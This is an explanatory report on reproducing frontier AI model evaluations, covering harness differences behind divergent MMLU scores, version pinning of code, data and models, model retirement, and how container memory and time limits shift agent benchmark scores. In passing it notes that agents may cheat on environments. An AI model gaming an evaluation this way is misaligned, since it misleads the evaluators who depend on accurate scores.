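# Reproducibility and shared infrastructure for frontier AI model evaluations

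## What an evaluation run consists of and what it means to reproduce one

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of test items with a procedure for running the model on them and scoring the results. Developers report evaluation scores when they release models, and governments use evaluations to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. A score depends on the wording of the prompts, the computers on which an AI agent works, the service that hosts the model and the rule that decides what counts as correct, as well as on the model itself. A result is reproducible if the same people, or others, can obtain it again. Shared infrastructure is the common software, file formats and computing platforms that make it practical to try.

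The software used to run a benchmark can substantially change a model's score. In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with one evaluation program and 48.8% with another, using the same weights and questions. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap after users noticed that the company's public leaderboard placed the model far below the 63.4% reported in Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023). The leaderboard used a harness (software that feeds items to a model, records its outputs and computes scores) from the non-profit EleutherAI. Hugging Face ran several models through that harness, Stanford's HELM and the code of the benchmark's creators.

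| Model | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 |

The prompts differed slightly. EleutherAI's version left out a line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. The scoring rules differed more. The original code compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if some other word was more probable. HELM took the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) from the whole vocabulary, so a model got no credit if that token was something other than one of the four letters. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of complete answers, letter and text together.

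No fixed correction converts the scores in one column into those in another. Under the EleutherAI harness, LLaMA 65B lost 15 points, GPT-NeoX gained seven and LLaMA 7B hardly moved. Falcon 40B scored higher than LLaMA 65B under that harness but lower than even LLaMA 30B under the other two. Volunteers soon rewrote EleutherAI's MMLU code to match the original. Stanford CRFM, the group behind HELM, introduced a leaderboard with standardized prompts in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) and published every raw prompt and prediction. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a shared database of evaluation results, treats LLaMA 65B's scores of 63.7 and 48.8 as two valid records with different harness labels. That seems right, since neither score came from a malfunction.

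### One item from start to finish

MMLU takes one model call per question, but testing an agent involves many more parts. In a capture-the-flag item, for example, which is a security exercise, the agent must find a secret string, the flag, on a target computer, and a program can check the answer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses this format extensively, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It also wrote Inspect, an open-source harness that can run such items.

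The harness first loads the item: an identifier, the instructions, any files for the target machine and the correct flag. Two teams' runs can differ at this step if they use different versions of the dataset or draw different subsets. Batzner and colleagues reran a HELM evaluation on matching product listings, using the published recipe and the same random seed. All 1,000 of their items had the same identifiers as the official ones, but none had the same contents. A different version of pandas, a data-handling library, had changed the order of a table's rows before sampling.

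Next, the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control loop that turn a model into an agent) combines the instructions with a general system message and descriptions of the available tools. Teams word these differently even for plain questions. Epoch AI, a research group, compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, and found four different templates and default temperatures (the setting for randomness in the output) of 0, 0.5 and 1. Varying the prompt and temperature moved one open model's average score between 74% and 80%, which is within the noise for such a short test. The choice of scaffold has a much larger effect on agent items.

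The prompt then passes through a client library, and perhaps a gateway (a server that manages all calls to model providers), to a provider that runs the weights on its own hardware. Even when two teams use the same model name, the model version, programming interface, message template, inference software and output length limit can differ. Epoch AI found some providers that returned empty responses and others that cut responses off below the length they advertised.

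The model's reply may contain a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files on the target machine. The model does not run the command itself. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that Inspect handles the tool call in its main process and runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The output returns to the model as a new message, and the loop continues until the agent submits a flag or reaches a limit. Installed software, network access, time limits and hardware can all differ between runs, and a sandbox with too little memory can make a capable agent fail. Each command also changes the state in which the next one runs, so early mistakes can compound.

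A grader then decides whether the agent solved the item. For a flag, the grader only compares two strings. Other items need a test suite, a second model with a written rubric, or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the grader should look for the reservation in the database. Teams can grade different things, use different grader models, or treat infrastructure errors differently. In its comparison of providers, Epoch AI retried failed calls up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. For the scores on its public hub, it normally makes sure no errors remain.

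The harness combines the grades into a score, usually an average over items and repeated attempts, and writes a log. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, an Inspect log contains the settings, each item's input, target, output and score, token counts, errors and, for many providers, the identifiers of individual requests. It can be several gigabytes. By default, Inspect stores the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for any calls that fail. A team that wants to check every raw request and response later has to change this setting before the run.

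### Four ways to reproduce a result

The usual terms for repeating a result are defined inconsistently. In 2020, the computing society ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other fields (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). A result now counts as reproduced when a different team obtains it with the same setup, and as replicated when a different team obtains it with its own setup. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* adds "repeatability" for researchers who repeat their own work. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) instead reserves "replicability" for separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. It is safer to describe what a team did, and there are four main possibilities.

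The least demanding way to reproduce a run is to recompute the score from saved transcripts, without calling the tested model again. A second person applies the scoring rules to the stored attempts. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes how to do this in Inspect with either the original grader or a new one. A match shows that the published number follows from the record, but not that the model would behave the same way if run again or that the test items measure what their authors intended.

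This check can still find a lot. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited his own ranking of eight models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt. Of seven claims and assumptions, only one remained strongly supported. Two equally defensible rules for merging repeated measurements gave different results for four of the eight models. Sarkar could redo most of the analysis offline because he had kept 293 raw outputs and not just summary tables. The National Academies recommend sharing such outputs wherever a step is nondeterministic and cannot, in principle, be reproduced.

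Recomputing a score is less self-contained when the grader is itself a model, because Inspect's rescoring command may call a model service again, according to UK AISI's documentation page *inspect score*. *CARE-MH* (2026), a study of mental-health evaluations, replaced retired grader models with newer ones and got different assessments of identical responses. Graders that inspect the sandbox create a similar problem. The transcript may not contain the files or database entries the grade depended on, so the team has to save those too.

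A second team can also rerun the evaluation with the same items, code, sandbox, settings and model, but fresh attempts. If the two results agree within the margin that random sampling allows, the first did not depend on one lucky run or one team's machines. Both could still be wrong, because a faulty grader will reject the same good answers again. Greater consistency did not mean greater accuracy in Sarkar's study, where Mistral Large 3 gave slightly more consistent output than the smaller Ministral 3 but recovered 84% of the marked elements, compared with Ministral 3's 94%.

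Reruns often fail before they reach that point. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and appeared to supply complete code and data. Only five of these could be run, and none fully reproduced the published results. One paper had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages, but 15 reruns gave a 95% interval of 45.6% to 55.3%. The paper had not named the exact version of GPT-4, so nobody can tell from the reruns whether the original figure was wrong or the model had changed.

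A third option is to rebuild the setup independently, using only the published description. Matching scores show that the description contains what matters, and make it less likely that a hidden bug in one team's code explains the result. The near-identical MMLU results from HELM and the original code are one example. Another is Epoch AI's observation that developers' GPQA-Diamond scores match those of independent runs, even though practitioners mostly write their own implementations. A mismatch is harder to interpret. Hugging Face could not tell from EleutherAI's score of 48.8 alone who had erred, or whether anyone had, and had to compare three code bases to explain it.

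Finally, a second team can check whether new items or another type of test lead to the same conclusion, for instance that a model gives inexperienced attackers meaningful help. Agreement supports the conclusion better than more reruns would, since reruns share the faults of the original items, but it does not verify any particular score. Disagreement may only mean that the two evaluations measure different abilities, since UK AISI found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity. The institute intends its automated tests to give an indication of what expert probing and studies with human users will find, and it warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

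### Why frontier models are harder to test repeatably

A team can keep the model unchanged between runs if its weights are downloadable. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) pinned the weights and the serving software by digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so that all ten repetitions queried the same model. The study left out OpenAI's GPT models partly because outsiders cannot pin them. It ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash once, through Google's service, and did not claim that the result would repeat.

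Most frontier models are closed in this way, and outsiders reach them only through a provider. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) lists three consequences: providers retire named versions, update models without notice, and may wrap requests in templates that customers cannot see. Retirement is the easiest to observe. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), a replication, had to finish all its work with one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before that version's deprecation date. Sarkar found that ten of the fifteen models his study named had disappeared from their hosting service about ten weeks after he took his measurements. Those were mostly models with open weights, so retirement is a risk with any hosted model. Unlike closed models, open-weight models can still be served elsewhere, though Sarkar could not prove which weights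 had produced the responses he measured.

Closed models explain only some failed reruns. Angermeir and colleagues found that retired models were the only obstacle specific to commercial systems. Missing files, unspecified library versions and coding errors stopped at least as many attempts, and authors can prevent all three.

Agents make repetition more expensive. One attempt can take hours and many model calls, and a small difference near the start can change the rest of the attempt. Cost limited repetition even in simpler work. Angermeir and colleagues planned up to 30 repetitions per study within a budget of $500, but they ran the translation experiment only 15 times because each repetition cost about $30.

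Some test content also has to stay secret, either because it describes routes to serious harm or because a public item can end up in training data or in an agent's web search results. UK AISI therefore wants ways to protect its tests, such as guarantees that companies will not log them. This secrecy conflicts with accuracy, because Epoch AI notes that a developer's own service could act as the reference for how a model should perform but often has weaker data security than other hosts, so evaluators may avoid it for private items. Testing before release is another barrier to reproduction, since UK AISI works with unreleased models and asks developers for versions without the usual refusals, which the public never gets to use. For such results, an outsider's only exact check may be to rescore the transcripts under controlled access.

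### Who builds and runs an evaluation

Three kinds of staff share the work. Researchers choose the claim to test, the models and the settings, and they analyse the results. Domain experts, such as biologists or security specialists, supply subject knowledge. At UK AISI, they write the rubrics for automatic graders, which are calibrated against human experts' scores. Infrastructure engineers maintain the harness, the sandboxes, the connections to providers and the log storage. They also have to anticipate what an agent will need. UK AISI found that some existing sandboxes ran Python code securely but gave agents no access to the internet or file systems, and it built its own.

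Researchers can distort a result through choices they never write down, such as Sarkar's merge rule, which moved his headline figure by seven percentage points. Domain experts can also write items that are clear only to themselves. Anthropic's test for an item is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt. It cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, that identified one such risk: if the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, but the grader looks in one particular place, an agent can fail through no fault of its own. When a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at an item, Anthropic first suspects that the item is flawed.

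Engineering faults can be mistaken for properties of a model. An early version of Sarkar's study reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were "structurally inaccessible". The most likely cause was a 60-second timeout in his own software, which recorded slow answers as failed connections, and he withdrew the finding. Infrastructure problems can also limit which test items are included. Epoch AI reports that they led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when it tested o3 and o4-mini.

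Specialists from all three groups may need to examine a single failed attempt to find out what went wrong. UK AISI tries to do some of that work early by documenting and reviewing its methods, scoring rules and draft reports before it gets access to a model. Security restrictions can make failures harder to diagnose. The institute divides its staff into groups with different access and shares sensitive material only with those who need it, so the engineer who investigates a crash may not have permission to read the item that caused it.

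## Versioning code, data, prompts and models

A second team can rerun an evaluation only if it knows which version of each part the first team used, and some parts change every few days. UK AISI's *Changelog* lists eleven releases of the Inspect harness between 6 and 31 October 2026, and several could alter a score. The 6 October release fixed two scorers that had given full marks whenever normalization, which strips details such as punctuation, left the expected answer empty. The 9 October release corrected the order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that baselines "may shift on rerun".

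Pinning means naming one exact, unchangeable version of something. The safest name is a hash, an identifier computed from the content, because anyone who has the hash can check that they have the right content. Version numbers and model names are less safe because the person or company that assigned them can later apply them to different content.

| Part | What fixes it | How that can fail |
|---|---|---|
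| Evaluation code | Full hash of a git commit | The repository disappears, or the code downloads something else when it runs |
| Harness | Exact release number or commit hash | A shared platform upgrades the harness between runs |
| Dependencies | A list of exact versions, including packages that other packages require | The list covers only the packages the team chose itself |
| Dataset | Revision hash, or a checksum of the files | The host removes the data, or a library changes the order of the items |
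| Prompts | The commit that contains their text | The harness adds or reorders text, or the prompt sits on a provider's server |
| Grader | Commit hash for the scoring code and rubric, exact identifier for a grader model | The code's default grader changes, or the provider retires the grader model |
| Container image | Digest (the hash of the image) | The team used a tag, and someone moved it |
| Tested model | Snapshot identifier, or a hash of the weights | The name is an alias that moves, or the provider retires the model |
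| Generation settings | Explicit values, saved with the run | A default changes, or the provider stops accepting a setting |

Code, data and images are files that a team can copy and check by hash, but for a closed model the team has only a name and the provider's promise about what that name refers to.

Batzner and colleagues' rerun with product listings showed that item identifiers are a weak check on a dataset. A checksum of the items as the model receives them would have exposed the difference immediately.

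Prompts are easiest to pin when they sit in the same repository as the code. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the company's hosted evaluation product and for the feature that let customers store reusable prompts on its servers. It tells users to move the prompt text into their own code. Prompts can also depend on the software around them. The prompt in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a test of research-level mathematics, lists the exact versions of eight Python libraries available to the model's code. Upgrading one of those libraries would therefore require a new prompt.

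### A pinned configuration file

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, runs Inspect evaluations on a shared cloud platform called Hawk. Users describe a run in a short text file. METR's *Running Evaluations* gives a minimal example that runs one item of MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a set of short programming exercises.

| Entry | Value in the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
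| Task package | UK AISI's `inspect_evals` repository at commit `dac86bcfdc090f78ce38160cef5d5febf0fb3670` | Anything the code downloads when it runs |
| Task | `mbpp` | Nothing beyond the above |
| Model package | `openai` | The version of OpenAI's client library |
| Model | `gpt-4o-mini` | How OpenAI serves the model, and for how long |
| Limit | 1 item | Which item comes first, if the data change order |

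When a user submits the file, Hawk installs the repository as it stood at that commit and runs the task named `mbpp`. The 40 characters are a hash that git, the version-control program, computes from all the files in the repository and the commit's author, date, message and previous commit's hash. Barring a deliberate forgery, any edit to the MBPP code or its commit history changes the hash.

Suppose the user had written `main` in place of the hash. `main` is a branch, a label that git moves forward with each new commit. If a maintainer changed the MBPP scorer on Tuesday, runs on Monday and Wednesday would use different scorers, even though the configuration file had not changed. Leaving out the reference has the same effect. METR warns that two runs of one file can "silently use different code", and that somebody else's change can break an evaluation that used to work.

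A tag, such as `v1.2`, is less risky because people expect it to stay on one commit. But anyone with sufficient rights to the repository can move it to another commit, and again the configuration file would look the same. METR therefore recommends hashes for all git packages. People still use labels because they are easier to read than hashes, and METR's own instructions for adding an agent use the release label `metr_agents/v0.3.20`.

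Hawk warns the user about every git package that lacks a full 40-character hash. The warning comes after submission, so by default it does not stop the run, but whoever operates a copy of Hawk can set it to refuse the run instead. That setting seems better for results a team intends to publish.

The example does not mention Inspect because Hawk installs the same version that it runs on. If another package requires a newer version, installation fails and the user has to resolve the conflict, so Inspect never upgrades unnoticed within a job. Users can choose a different version by naming it in the file, and Hawk warns them if they name Inspect without an exact version number.

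Hawk's own version of Inspect changes over time. METR's *Managing Your Deployment* describes how an operator moves it to a new release or commit with a script and then tests the platform by running real evaluations on real models. The same configuration file can therefore run under different versions of Inspect before and after an upgrade. To repeat a result, a team has to copy the Inspect version from the log or write it into the file from the start.

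Hawk's cluster also ignores any package release less than a week old, apart from Inspect and a companion testing package. If a file requests a newer release, installation fails, and the user can either wait or pin the package's commit hash instead. The delay gives others time to discover malicious or broken releases, but it does little for reproducibility because an unpinned package still changes a week later. METR describes no warning for ordinary packages without a version number, so the `openai` client library in the example could change between runs without notice. Pinning `inspect_evals` to a commit fixes its list of required packages, but where that list allows a range of versions, the installer still chooses one at install time.

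A grader that is a model needs pinning too. METR asks users to declare every model that a run may call, because Hawk cannot detect models named in a task's arguments. Hawk's restricted credentials let a run call only the models declared in its file, so an undeclared grader causes a visible failure. UK AISI's *Task Configuration* shows a common way of writing a model-based scorer, in which the code uses the model the user has assigned as grader, or a default such as GPT-4o if the user has not assigned one. Pinning the code also pins that default. Without pinning, an update could change the grader for every user who relies on the default.

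Container images have tags and digests that correspond to git's tags and hashes. Hawk accepts a custom image for the machine that runs the harness only with an explicit tag or a digest, and it rejects the tag `latest`, which by convention refers to the newest version. Nobody can move a tag to a different image in Hawk's own store for these images. For the sandboxes in which agents work, one of METR's sample files falls back on `latest` when an item does not specify a version, so task authors have to pin those images themselves.

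### Restoring a run from its log

The command that started a run is often an incomplete record of its settings. Inspect takes settings from several places: the task's code, a script that modifies the task, a settings file called `.env`, environment variables and the command line. If two conflict, Inspect uses the one later in this list. According to UK AISI's *Options*, Inspect looks for a `.env` file in the current folder and, if there is none, in the folders above it. A forgotten `.env` file can therefore set the temperature or even the model for a run whose command specifies neither.

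Inspect can recover an evaluation's settings from its log. The command `inspect log export-config` writes a file with the task, the model, any models in other roles such as grader, the generation settings, the scaffold (which Inspect calls a solver) and the evaluation settings. Passing that file to `inspect eval --run-config` starts a new run with the same settings. Command-line options override the file, so a second team can, for example, change only the model.

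This differs from Inspect's `eval-retry` command, which finishes an interrupted run and reuses the completed items. A retry is useful after a network failure, but it does not test whether a finished result will recur. Retrying also runs code named in the log and uses the log's model endpoint and sandbox settings, so UK AISI advises against retrying a log from an untrusted source.

An exported file names the task but does not contain its code. The log records which versions of Inspect and `inspect_evals` the run used, and the second team has to install those first. Users can replace the dataset or scorer in the task's code or with a script that calls Inspect's `task_with()` function, but not from the command line. If the first team replaced the scorer in such a script, the second team needs the script too.

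The export feature also depends on the version of Inspect. Until the release of 6 October 2026, Inspect rejected exported files that specified how to count tokens towards a limit, because it treated that setting as an unknown generation option.

Restoring a run's settings does not restore things outside the team's control that have since changed. A dataset may have vanished from its host, or a website that an agent consulted may have new content. The provider may also refuse a setting it once accepted. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and two related controls on random sampling as removed from the API version dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request sets any of them. Earlier API versions still accept them for older models, but return the same error for non-default values on Claude 4.7 and later. An exported file with a temperature of 0 may therefore accurately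 describe a run that the provider no longer allows, so teams should record the API version along with the settings.

### Model snapshots, aliases and retirement

A model snapshot is one fixed set of weights with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot. For example, Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that version. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, and it recommended using full snapshot names in production. An evaluation that used an alias could therefore test two different models under the same name in consecutive weeks.

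Anthropic changed its naming with Claude 4.6. Its *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers to one fixed snapshot even though it has no date, and that any updated model gets a new identifier. `claude-sonnet-4-5` has the same format, but Anthropic can point it to a different snapshot. Researchers should therefore report which kind of name they used, or give the dated form where one exists. Even a fixed identifier covers only the weights and configuration, since Anthropic can still change the software that serves them.

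An identifier is no longer useful once the provider retires the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after it is retired. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November, 14 months after the date in the snapshot's name. Claude Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027.

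OpenAI's written policy is more generous, promising at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, though preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI also reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o mini, the model in METR's example, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it plans to shut the model down on 14 January 2027. After that date, the commit hash in the file will still retrieve the same MBPP code, but the run will fail on OpenAI's standard service.

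OpenAI's API returns a shutdown date for models that have one, so teams can check it with a script before starting a long study. OpenAI may also sell dedicated capacity that outlasts a model's shutdown. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it operates. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own dates, so a retired Claude model may remain available there for a while, served by different software. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again, but it has set no date. Until then, saved outputs are the only part of a run on a retired model that outsiders can examine.

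### When a revised evaluation needs a new version number

Maintainers have to correct evaluations, and a correction can make old and new scores incomparable. UK AISI's `inspect_evals` collection contains more than 200 tasks, each with a version such as 3-A. UK AISI's *Task Versioning* requires a new number whenever a change to the scoring, dataset or prompt, a bug fix, or any other change could give the same model a different result. The letter changes when users may have to alter the way they call the task, for example because an option has been renamed from `max_toks` to `max_tokens`. Scores from 3-A and 3-B are therefore comparable, but those from 3-A and 4-A may not be.

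MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for agents, went through two such changes in February 2026. In version 3-A, the maintainers dropped a competition about whales because it was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit for each item to six minutes and made the processor and memory allowances adjustable. UK AISI's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses the second change in a cautionary example with made-up scores, where GPT-4o produces valid submissions for 90.9% of items under version 3 and GPT-5 for 95.5% under version 4. The longer time limit could account for some or all of the improvement. Even under a single version, the gap would be weak evidence of improvement, because it is smaller than GPT-4o's standard error of 6.1 points, and UK AISI treats differences within about two standard errors as noise.

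To make such a comparison fair, a team can rerun the old model on the new version or run the new model on the old version. Both cost money, and both may become impossible. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and its remaining GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027, after which teams can't run either model on a new version of the test. The old version may need data that is no longer available, as with the whale competition, and it still has whatever faults led the maintainers to revise it. When a revision is expected, the safest course is to run the older models on it before they are shut down.

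Terminal-Bench (2026) made a larger revision in version 2.1, released on 6 May, which fixed 28 of its 89 command-line tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* sorts the faults into three groups: time or hardware limits too tight for valid solutions, instructions that did not match the tests, and outside dependencies that had changed since the benchmark was created. Tasks in the last group had in effect changed while the version number stayed at 2.0, so even two scores labelled 2.0 may not be comparable if they were recorded months apart.

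*Benchmarks as Software* compared 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). The old ranking was mostly sound, although the old scores understated what some agents could do. Because the gains varied, adding a fixed number of points to a 2.0 score does not reliably give the 2.1 score. The stable ranking does not justify mixing versions in one table, because if a new agent scores ten points higher on 2.1 than an older agent did on 2.0, its entire lead may come from the repairs.

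Even "2.1" may be too vague. Under the scheme in Terminal-Bench's *Versioning*, the first two numbers correspond to a git branch, and a third number increases with each correction to it. A report that gives only the first two numbers therefore names a branch whose contents can change, as does a Hawk file that specifies `main`.

Maintainers disagree about whether a harness upgrade should change an evaluation's version number. UK AISI's rules do not list it as a reason for a new number, and the log records the harness version separately. Epoch AI does change the number. The change history in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists two new versions, in December 2025 and January 2026, that only upgraded Inspect. An earlier version marked a decision to let up to 2% of items fail without failing the whole run. Epoch AI's practice puts more information into a single number, but it also creates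 many versions whose scores probably differ very little.

If only the answer key or the scoring rule was wrong, a team can rescore the saved answers, but if the question itself was wrong, the team has to run the model again because the saved answers are to a different question. Epoch AI found that several models had correctly solved a public FrontierMath problem as printed, but the statement contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Version 2, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI kept version 1 available so readers can still see what the earlier scores measured.

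## Containers, resource limits and network access

The computer an agent works on is part of the test, even when every version is pinned. Evaluators usually provide it as a container, which is a group of programs with its own file system, isolated from the rest of the machine. The file system comes from a container image, which holds the operating system's files, the installed software and any files the item needs. If the harness starts a new container from the same image for every attempt, each agent begins with the same files, without any changes made by earlier agents.

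A second team should start from the finished image, because rebuilding it from its Dockerfile (the list of build instructions) can give something different. Those instructions often download whatever packages are current that day, and even an immediate rebuild may not match exactly. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) examines this by building each Dockerfile twice with the same tools and comparing the hashes. The paper separates bitwise from semantic reproducibility, since a changed timestamp can alter a hash without affecting how the software behaves.

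A container image includes files but not a processor, memory or a network connection, so two teams using the same image can still give agents different conditions. Harbor's *Core Concepts* describes a harness, built by the Terminal-Bench team, that runs the same task locally or on any of about a dozen commercial sandbox services, with one command-line option to switch between them. But *Benchmarks as Software* notes that Docker, the usual choice for local runs, and Daytona, one of the services, differ in how they isolate file systems, enforce memory limits and connect the agent to the grader.

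Some teams now publish these conditions. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs faster, lists the processor model, the cores (four or eight) and memory (4 to 32 GiB) allotted to each task, and the eight-hour time limit. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, documents its hardware in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* because infrastructure may affect coding scores.

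The configured values can still differ from what the agent gets. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, each container had a recorded memory limit of 8 GiB, but the system did not enforce it. The prompt also told the agent how much memory and how many processors it had. Anyone who reruns the test with different resources has to edit the prompt too, or the agent will plan around the wrong figures.

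### Anthropic's resource experiment

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. The company was running the benchmark on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

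The cause was the way the cluster enforced memory limits. Container software has separate settings for the guaranteed allocation, which is the memory it reserves in advance, and the limit at which it kills the container. Terminal-Bench recommended one amount per task, and Anthropic's cluster used that amount for both. If a task specified 2 GB, its container was killed as soon as it needed slightly more, even briefly. The sandbox service behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

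Brief memory peaks are normal for coding agents. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured two models on 144 tasks and found a steady base of about 185 MB, with bursts during tool calls that raised peak memory to up to 15.4 times the average. Demand also varied by a factor of 1.8 between runs of the same task, so an agent can stay under a limit on one attempt and be killed for exceeding it on the next.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting guaranteed each container the recommended amount of resources and killed it if it used more, while the most generous had no cap. The infrastructure error rate fell with each looser setting, from 5.8% under the strictest to 2.1% at three times the recommended amount and 0.5% without a cap. The success rate was six percentage points higher without a cap than under the strictest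 setting, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

As resource limits rose to three times the specification, far fewer containers crashed, but the change in score stayed within the noise (p = 0.40). In Anthropic's data, most of the crashed attempts had not been heading for a correct solution anyway. Above three times the specification, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost four. Fewer crashes could explain less than half of that gain, even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded.

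Anthropic explains that agents could now use memory-intensive methods, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites. One Terminal-Bench task asks agents to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, to data. Some models begin by installing the standard Python data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in library and need far less memory. The limit therefore affects whether the task rewards using few resources or making good use of plentiful ones, both of which are reasonable to test.

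The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Epoch AI considers the environment's effect on scores moderate compared with the scaffold's, and usually small unless something is broken or agents can cheat. That assessment fits SWE-bench better than Terminal-Bench, whose tasks more often involve heavy installation and compilation.

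Anthropic repeated its main finding on several Claude models, and the effect had the same direction each time, though its size varied. Anthropic thinks the pattern holds for other companies' models but has not tested this rigorously. It also observed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly when busy, but it describes this observation as anecdotal.

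Its main recommendation is to specify both a guaranteed allocation and a higher kill limit for each task. Evaluators should set the two so that scores at each differ by no more than noise, and should publish the multiplier. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the specification kept the difference within noise and removed about two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, Anthropic used this setup for the Terminal-Bench score it published with Claude Opus 4.6.

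A resource limit can affect scores even when the measured difference is within noise, and in a small enough experiment almost any limit would pass that test. Teams that calibrate limits this way should therefore also report the smallest difference they could have detected. In Anthropic's data, scores across the moderate settings still varied by almost two points. The company advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points until the setups are documented and matched.

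Terminal-Bench 2.1 used a different rule. Where a resource limit had caused failures, it generally raised the limit to at least 1.5 times the observed usage of the reference solution and the tests. This ensures that the task is solvable and keeps it about as hard as its author intended, but another valid solution may still exceed the limit, since an agent may explore more or use heavier tools than the author did. Anthropic's calibration would detect that problem, so it makes sense to use both rules.

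Exposing more processor cores to a container can make a task fail. In one Terminal-Bench task, builds ran out of memory because the container exposed too many cores and the builds ran too many jobs in parallel. *Benchmarks as Software* describes how Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, fixed this by capping the visible cores. This and other environment repairs, such as installing a utility whose absence had crashed the agent, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Z.ai had adapted the container images to one scaffold, Claude Code, so other agents might gain less.

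### Time limits and shared machines

Most agent evaluations also limit time. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with and without its memory and time limits. It reports that removing the limits typically raises scores by 5 to 10 points, but its results for individual models range from 0.7 to 11.9.

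| Model | Score with limits (%) | Score without limits (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6 | 66.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 0.7 |

Each score has a margin of error of roughly four points. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same with the limits in place, but GPT-5.2 led by eight points without them. Most of the gains came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out. The team removed both kinds of limit together, so its figures do not show how much each contributed.

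*Benchmarks as Software* varied the time limit separately, allowing agents up to 32 times the original limit. Under the original limits, more than half of failed attempts ended in a timeout. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with one scaffold than with a faster one, and the longer limit closed most of that gap. A score under a fixed time limit therefore measures speed as well as ability, which is fine if the report states this.

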